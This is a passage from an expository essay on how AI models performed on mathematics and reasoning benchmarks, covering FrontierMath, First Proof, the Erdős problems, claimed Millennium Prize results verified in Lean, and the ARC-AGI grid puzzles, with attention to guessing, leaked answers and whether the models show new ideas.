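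It is harder to say whether the models had the kind of idea they lacked in 2025. Persistence can solve some problems that nearly every contestant fails. Almost nobody solved problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which required a proof about a certain kind of function. People prove general properties of the function, starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof solved the problem by applying the given condition over and over, which produced a long, tedious analysis of separate cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide looked like AlphaProof's.

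Burnham had proposed comparing machine proofs with that guide to tell insight from grinding. The 2026 announcements included scores but no such comparison, so they are good evidence that models can now solve very hard contest problems but much weaker evidence of creativity.

In June 2026 experts met at Harvard for two days to mark AI solutions to First Proof, a set of ten previously unseen research-level problems. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws. The best model solved six problems, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the models were particularly good at finding obscure references. IMO problems are supposed to be solvable without knowledge of such literature, but a model that has this knowledge may need fewer new ideas than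 a contestant does.

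## FrontierMath: how models reached answers to expert problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics more advanced than olympiad problems. A computer checks only the final answer, whereas olympiad markers read the whole proof, so a model that guesses a formula correctly scores as well as one that proves it. The best score was about 2% when the benchmark launched in November 2024, and by September 2026 it was 98% on the hardest problems. In 2025, mathematicians who read some of the models' working found wide knowledge and informed guessing but few new ideas.

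### The problems

Epoch AI collected the original problems from more than 60 mathematicians and has published only a dozen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate mathematics to problems for an advanced graduate student to explore, and Tier 4 as research-level. Tiers 1 to 3 had 300 problems, and Tier 4, which came later, had 50. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The answer is often a whole number or a formula. Models may write and run programs while they work.

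*LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes three scales on which the problem writers rated their FrontierMath problems. Background is the amount of mathematics the solver must know. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours the expert would then need to compute the answer. Creativity is close to one sense of depth, the need for a new idea, and execution is close to another, the number of dependent steps.

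Two Fields Medalists looked at some of the research-level problems for the launch. Terence Tao expected that, in the near term, solving them without an expert in the area would take someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw and thought they were at a different level of difficulty from Olympiad problems. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

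For Tier 4, Epoch AI paid mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a weekend in May 2025 when thirty of them met in Berkeley to finish the set. Ken Ono, a number theorist, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level problem. It looked up the literature, solved a simpler version first and had the answer in about ten minutes. Early scores on Tier 4 were low partly because the mathematicians were looking for problems that a leading model failed. Testing the problems on o4-mini also removed those it could solve by a lucky guess.

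These are some of the best scores on Tier 4:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% (corrected problems) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% (corrected problems) |

The first four scores come from Epoch AI's tests, reported in posts such as *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Fable score comes from a company blog, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), and is less certain. The last score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and would correspond to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems then in the tier. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the one Tier 4 problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the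 tier saturated.

### Faulty problems and OpenAI's access

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. These included 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If no model could have got credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three-fifths of that maximum. The real maximum may have been higher, since a model may sometimes guess what a faulty question was meant to ask. But some of the jump from 38% to 88% must come from the corrections, so scores from before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable.

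The errors had been easy to miss because few people could see the problems, and even the public ones got little attention. In March 2025 David Matolcsi, a former Olympiad silver medallist, noticed within five minutes that the first public example, which had been online for four months, made no sense as written. Its author agreed that a formula was wrong, though he had heard that models still found approaches that gave roughly the right answer.

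The other worry was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI owned the 300 original problems and had nearly all of their solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this connection and got it only around the time of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection. Epoch AI promised to withhold the solutions to 50 problems, but the economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still get the questions, which it could pay people to answer.

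Tier 4 provides a better check, because Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of these 20, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others. Memorised answers would have produced the opposite pattern. The withheld problems may have been easier, which could hide a small advantage from leaked answers. But AI systems have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, including the withheld ones, so leaks can't explain much of the final result.

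OpenAI also reported much higher scores for its own models than Epoch AI measured. According to OpenAI, o3-mini solved 32% of the problems when it could run programs, whereas Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). The 32% may well be genuine, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was fairly sure that nobody outside OpenAI could get that score from the public version.

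### What mathematicians found in o3-mini's working

OpenAI gave Epoch AI 29 of the complete chains of thought that o3-mini produced when OpenAI tested it on FrontierMath problems. Outsiders can rarely read a model's complete chain of thought. Fourteen mathematicians rated and commented on the 29 for *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025). The model had answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly.

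The mathematicians all thought the model was extremely knowledgeable. It was fairly good at finding the right theorem, even though authors had sometimes disguised which technique a problem needed. It scored at least 3 out of 5 for this on about two-thirds of the problems. It also tried small experiments to explore a problem and would do tedious calculations. One mathematician called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner", meaning that it looked at examples, guessed the general rule and worked from that guess.

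The model usually did not check the rule. In one case it got the right answer from a correct conjecture that it did not try to prove. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", and it happened in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. But more than half of the correct solutions got full marks for solving the problem as its author had intended.

The mathematicians mainly criticised the model for lacking creativity. One wrote that it tried a few favourite ideas and then made no real progress. Another compared it to a graduate student who has read a great deal and can name many results but cannot extend them. About three-quarters of the chains of thought contained invented or misremembered material, such as formulas with gaps where the model could not recall a term. Only about 18% of the wrong answers came very close to a correct solution.

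The study is small, covers a single model, and uses examples that OpenAI supplied. Its findings also depend on the model's written reasoning accurately showing how it reached its answers. But specialists read the actual attempts, which gives much better evidence of the model's methods than a score does.

Epoch AI later found a similar pattern in a different model. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, it compared the model's results on Tiers 1 to 3 with the problem authors' ratings. The model did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precise execution (−0.24). The correlation for creativity was only −0.09, which could be chance. Epoch AI's explanation for this weaker correlation is that knowledge can replace creativity. For example, one author believed that a formula his problem relied on had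 never appeared in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

### Guessing a formula

Deep Think's work on one of the public problems is an example of guessing. The problem concerns a procedure called stack-sorting. In a simplified version, the numbers from 1 to *k* start in random order. The procedure moves the largest to the end, then does the same separately with the numbers that stood before it and the numbers that stood after it. The order 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3, which has one descent, a place where a number is followed by a smaller one. The other five orders of three numbers all become 1, 2, 3, so the average number of descents is 1/6. The task is to find what happens to the average when the list is very long.

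A program can try every order of a short list. The averages themselves are not very revealing, but a pattern appears if one adds 1 to each and divides by *k* + 1:

| *k* | Average descents | (Average + 1) / (*k* + 1) | Decrease from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 7/24 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 5/12 | 17/60 | 1/120 |
| 5 | 83/120 | 203/720 | 1/720 |

The denominators in the last column are 3 × 2 × 1, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on, which mathematicians write as 3!, 4!, 5! and 6!. If this continues forever, the third column approaches

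$$\frac12-\frac1{3!}-\frac1{4!}-\frac1{5!}-\cdots = 3-e \approx 0.2817$$

where *e* ≈ 2.71828 is the base of natural logarithms. A random list of a million numbers should then have about 281,717 descents after sorting. That is correct, but nothing in the table explains why the factorials appear or guarantees that they continue. The mathematician Colin Defant published a formula for this in 2020, and proving it takes a good deal of theory.

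Deep Think sometimes remembered the formula, although it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI notes that this problem is easier than most of the benchmark and that contributors designed the actual benchmark problems to resist such guesses. One contributor said he had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement, but that another, Daniel Litt, had not fully taken it in.

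An answer can also be right when the reasoning is wrong. Epoch AI gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 Olympiad about a snail that must cross a board with hidden monsters. The correct answer is 3, the number of attempts the snail needs to guarantee a crossing. The model answered 3 in four of ten tries, each time with a strategy that does not work, and FrontierMath would have given those four tries full marks. The model may have remembered the answer, since the problem was already public.

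### How many ideas the problems needed

Around the time of the o3 announcement, Glazer wrote that most of the models' Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Even so, o3's score of 25% shocked him, and he expected the model to "crush the IMO".

Matolcsi (2025), in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, started from the failure of that prediction. He found that o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem, and that it did worse on Hungarian school competitions than he had in ninth grade. One problem asks whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and makes a jump of each length exactly once. It can, because it can always jump far away to unused numbers, leaving room to come back to the smallest number it has missed or to make the shortest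 jump it hasn't yet made. The model kept giving the wrong answer, though four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved the problem.

Matolcsi's explanation was that many FrontierMath problems turned out to be "idea-less". He had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, and found it surprisingly hard to get creative ones in that format. Usually the main idea is obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly. He also noted that OpenAI reported 28% for o3-mini on Tier 3, barely below its overall score, so the tiers did not seem to measure what was hard for a model.

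After Glazer replied, he acknowledged a weakness in his comparison. He had tested the public o3-mini, while the 32% came from OpenAI's version, which reasoned for far longer and was fairly good at catching its own mistakes. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3-mini also did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. It is also hard to tell which problems need ideas. The contributor who had guarded against guessing called the grasshopper problem easy and very standard, and had written training material on the method. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, was amazed when o3-mini solved a problem of his that he thought required creative leaps, though Deep Think, a later and generally stronger model, failed it.

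It is also reasonable for a model to skip a proof that nobody asked for. Epoch AI's instructions give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a proof, so proving a conjecture helps the model's score only by making a wrong answer less likely. Mathematicians also guess from small cases, although they normally try to prove the guess afterwards. Guessing without a proof does harm when a plausible first answer is wrong. In one school problem from GSM8K, a company must deliver 80 flagstones weighing 75 pounds each, using trucks that carry 2,000 pounds. Dividing the total weight by 2,000 gives exactly 3 trucks, but a truck can hold only 26 whole flagstones, so the company needs 4. People also get this problem wrong, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly did in May 2026.

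The later scores are the strongest evidence against Matolcsi's explanation. If a third of the problems happened to need no ideas, a model that could solve only those would have scored about a third. Matolcsi had said that he would not know what to make of a score of 60%. A score of 98% is easier to interpret because it cannot come from a minority of problems that needed no ideas, particularly in a tier whose authors had tested their questions against a strong model.

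A model's success on these problems could still come from knowledge. Every Tier 4 problem has a solution that its author already knew, and much of what that solution needs is probably in the literature. When Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem on random matrices, the problem's author, Jonathan Novak, said that the model had used exactly the approach he had in mind, and that the same argument works for a large class of such problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known that the preprint existed (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Finding and using an obscure paper is a research skill, but the author meant to test a different one.

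There is little other evidence on how the 2026 models reached their answers. Several mathematicians reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions and were mostly positive, though some criticised a lack of precision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Reviewers had made the same complaint about o3-mini.

Tests that require proofs are another way to check whether the newest models rely on guessing. The October round of First Proof (2026) deducted points for wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and a system that an academic team had built around it solved nine. Astra can therefore prove research-level results, though its score was lower than on Tier 4. All ten problems had known solutions of at most twelve pages. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved only 3% of 68 previously unsolved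 problems.

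## Unsolved mathematical problems

The problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 4 had known answers before any model tried them. An open problem has no known solution, so no answer can leak into a model's training data. A lucky guess also doesn't count, because mathematicians consider a problem solved only when somebody has proved the result. This makes open problems the strictest test of whether models can produce new mathematics. They are hard to grade, though, because there is no answer key and an expert may need weeks to read a long proof.

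### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms, and it rejects the proof if any step does not. This catches gaps that a human reader might miss when the prose is confident. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean.

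Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Problem 741 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the density of sets of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. Density has several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved part of the problem under one interpretation and proved it under another, while a third interpretation remains open. Lean can confirm both proofs, but a person has to decide which interpretation Erdős intended.

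The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. One safeguard is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another.

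Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has suggested asking about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

### The Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to whole fields, and others attracted almost no attention. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on a website. By September 2026 it had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

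In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published papers he had missed, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but it was not evidence that the model could solve open problems.

According to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), a 23-year-old used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 in just over 80 minutes. The problem had been open for 60 years.

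In a conversation that OpenAI (2026) summarised, Terence Tao explained such successes by saying that AI suits the "long tail" of mathematics, the many minor questions that few people have tried, especially where a solution is easy to verify. He added that frontier research still depends on human judgement and creativity. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he said that mathematicians used to study one problem at a time but can now attack thousands at once. A system that solved one problem in fifty would rarely help someone stuck on a particular question, but running it on all 652 unsolved Erdős problems would produce about 13 solutions.

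The only large early trial with a known number of attempts is consistent with this. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of the nine statements covered only a part or variant of a problem, and the system unambiguously settled just four problems.

Most announcements of solved problems leave out how many problems were attempted. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

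Bloom used to object to treating his website as a benchmark. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems. One is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Mathematicians had written numerous papers on the conjecture before OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved it. Bloom regards the solutions to the three problems as a watershed.

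### Sixty-eight chosen problems

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it, which is similar to the standard in Cotra's prediction about a journal paper. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. It had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

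GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI had not known Astra's prices in advance, so it accidentally let the model spend up to $572 on a problem. It therefore excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and different software. These are Astra's results over all attempts:

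| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. Two problems were solved on every attempt and most were never solved, so success depended much more on the problem than on luck. The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

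The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the score. The proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

The 3% score also soon became a poor guide to what AI could do with more resources. The list accompanying Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark showed 17 of the 68 problems solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model.

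Epoch AI has another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, that avoids formal proofs. It asks for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a curve with a particular property. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a custom program called a verifier checks each answer. Requiring such objects restricts the benchmark to a small part of mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable because the object does not exist. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

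### Erdős's "first serious problem"

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of *n* different positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same total.

The powers of two always work. For example, the 16 subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 (counting the empty one) have the totals 0 to 15. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, *N*, is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

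A short argument gets part of the way. The 2ⁿ totals are all different whole numbers between 0 and *nN*, so there must be room for them:

$$nN + 1 \ge 2^n, \quad\text{which gives}\quad N \ge \frac{2^n-1}{n}$$

For 20 numbers, this means the largest is at least 52,429, whereas the powers of two reach 524,288. Erdős and Moser later strengthened the bound by replacing the *n* in the denominator with √*n*, apart from a constant factor. Bohman found sets in which *N* is only about 22% of 2ⁿ. Nobody knew whether the percentage could fall towards zero.

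Astra proved that it can, so the conjecture is false. Its proof uses linear algebra, the mathematics of linear equations and of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If two subsets have the same total, subtracting one from the other gives zero, and any shared members cancel. For example, the subsets {1, 2} and {3} of the set {1, 2, 3} give 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. A set is acceptable if adding some of its numbers and subtracting others never gives zero. Astra constructed larger and larger matrices whose determinants (a standard measure of how much a matrix stretches volumes) shrink towards zero, then turned them into acceptable sets. The proof does not establish how many numbers are needed to reach a given percentage.

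These are familiar tools. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found that version more natural. Neither he nor Adamczewski says whether the central idea is new. They write that mathematicians have yet to digest any of Astra's five solutions, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. Specialists had been improving the bounds for decades, however, so the problem was not neglected.

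### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

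OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had found a case in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and check the proof in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

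There is strong evidence that the theorem is correct. The Lean code compiles, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had also run it through their own checkers. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own review. The proof uses an outside force on the fluid, which Clay's official statement of the problem allows, but the version without a force remains open.

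Mathematicians told NPR that the written proof, a 166-page paper, was almost unreadable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed in October that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean has therefore verified the theorem and the argument in the code, but a person still has to check the argument in the paper.

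The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public.

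OpenAI had its agents work on all six open Millennium problems, and in September it announced a solution to one. Even if the solution is correct, the problem was ripe for solving. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved.

### The 722 manuscripts and later claims

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. (Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives 719.) The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The most useful outside evidence is Epoch AI's list of solved problems, because Bloom chose those 68 problems before the release, so OpenAI could not have picked them to make its model look good. The list links to the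 Lean proofs, which anyone can rerun, but it covers only a small part of the collection.

OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. That proof would settle half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside physicists that OpenAI had convened declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem and published about a million lines of it. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

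The best-verified of these results, and one of the least understood, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it implies that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four of Buzzard's questions favourably. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says that no human understands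 it yet.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force. As of 22 November, they had not released the numerical data file that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the result.

### Wide search or new ideas?

Some mathematicians think much of this came from a wide search with known methods. Bloom's remarks about obscure problems support this view, and so does the Yang–Mills proof, which builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, the main ideas already existed, and the machine could carry out a much longer series of steps, each depending on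 earlier ones, than the available specialists had the time or patience for.

Problem 74 is harder to explain in this way, because the people who posed it expected the opposite answer. It concerns how many colours are needed to colour the points of an infinite network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very close to needing only two. Astra showed that if the pieces are close enough, three colours always suffice. It removed a few lines at a time until two colours were enough, then put the lines back and adjusted the colouring as it went. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary, and the cheapest of the six successful attempts cost only $47 and took five hours.

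The Riemann proof also seems to combine existing methods. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), which summarises Alpöge's statement, the breakthrough came when he and Claude combined several known techniques, with Claude suggesting important ideas. Even if the proof only recombines known techniques, everyone who had worked on the most famous open problem in mathematics had missed that combination. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing parts, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small tweak everyone had missed can solve even a famously difficult problem.

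Neglect therefore explains many of the early Erdős results well, but it is a poor explanation for problem 1 or the Riemann hypothesis. It is still unclear whether the models had new ideas, and it may remain so until mathematicians have read the proofs and tried their methods on other problems. Alpöge expects most of his own argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one.

Litt's description of his own research suggests that machines' mathematical ability may stay uneven. He finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving it. Much of his work is looking for the simplest situation that mathematicians don't understand, and solving problems comes second. Every benchmark of open problems supplies a finished question, so a system could master them all and still be poor at finding questions.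 Alpöge describes a similar division of work with Claude in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him.

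## ARC-AGI and games that must be learned during play

Wide reading should help models much less on the ARC-AGI benchmarks than in mathematics, because each puzzle or game has its own rules, which the solver has to work out on the spot. In mathematics, a model can use something it has read instead of coming up with a new idea, as when GPT-5.4 Pro used an obscure preprint to skip most of a FrontierMath problem. Models took about five years to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI. On the third version, they went from under 1% to almost full marks in about six months, partly because the test set-up changed.

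### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet set out the reasoning behind these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a program enough practice or by building their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

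A fair comparison of two learners has to account for both practice and prior knowledge. If one student reaches a certain standard of Spanish after 50 lessons and another after 500, the first may be the better learner, or she may already have spoken Italian. Chollet's solution was to use tasks that nobody has practised and that require only what everybody knows. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, lists this shared knowledge. It includes the facts that objects persist and move as wholes, that one shape can be inside another, and that some things act with a purpose.

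The first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out with Chollet's paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
             Before        After
Example 1    . 2 . . .     . . . . .
             . . . 5 5     . . . 5 5
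             3 . . 5 .     . . . 5 .

Example 2    4 4 4 . .     4 4 4 . .
             . 4 . . 1     . 4 . . .
             . . . . 1     . . . . .

Test         . . 6 6 .         ?
             3 . 6 6 .
             . . . . 2
```

The rule is to keep the largest shape and delete the rest, so the answer is the block of four 6s. But in both examples the colour that is kept also has the highest number. A model that reads the grid as text could get the right answer by keeping the highest number instead. If the lone 3 were an 8, that model would keep the 8 and be wrong.

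A model can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. In 2025, Melanie Mitchell's group studied this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using ConceptARC, a collection of ARC-style puzzles that each test a simple concept. The researchers asked models for the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged whether the rule captured the intended idea. When the grids were given as text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people, but their rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's. The models got far fewer grids right when given images, though they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it.

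Scores on the grids alone can therefore make a model look better or worse at abstraction than it is. The study relies on the models' own explanations, which is a common weakness, and it tested models released before the large gains of 2026.

### How the grid puzzles fell

Every version of ARC-AGI is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to the foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). An ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds on average. The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which trains the model further on each task's examples before it answers. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

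ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules. People take about five minutes per task. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with a score of 24%, using a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. Commercial reasoning models also improved quickly on the benchmark.

The foundation came to believe that some of this progress was due to practice. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, most tasks in the private test would resemble something the model had seen. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those are the numbers ARC uses for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor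 the colours.

This shows that the model knew the format, but not whether it had trained on generated puzzles or how much any such training helped. The public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour numbers from ordinary web pages.

A much smaller system provides better evidence that practice is enough. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that the company trained from scratch on ARC data in a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The model was not trained on ordinary text, but it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, and the public tasks may be easier than the private ones. If the figures are roughly right, a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being able to do anything else, which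 Chollet had designed the test to prevent.

### Games without instructions

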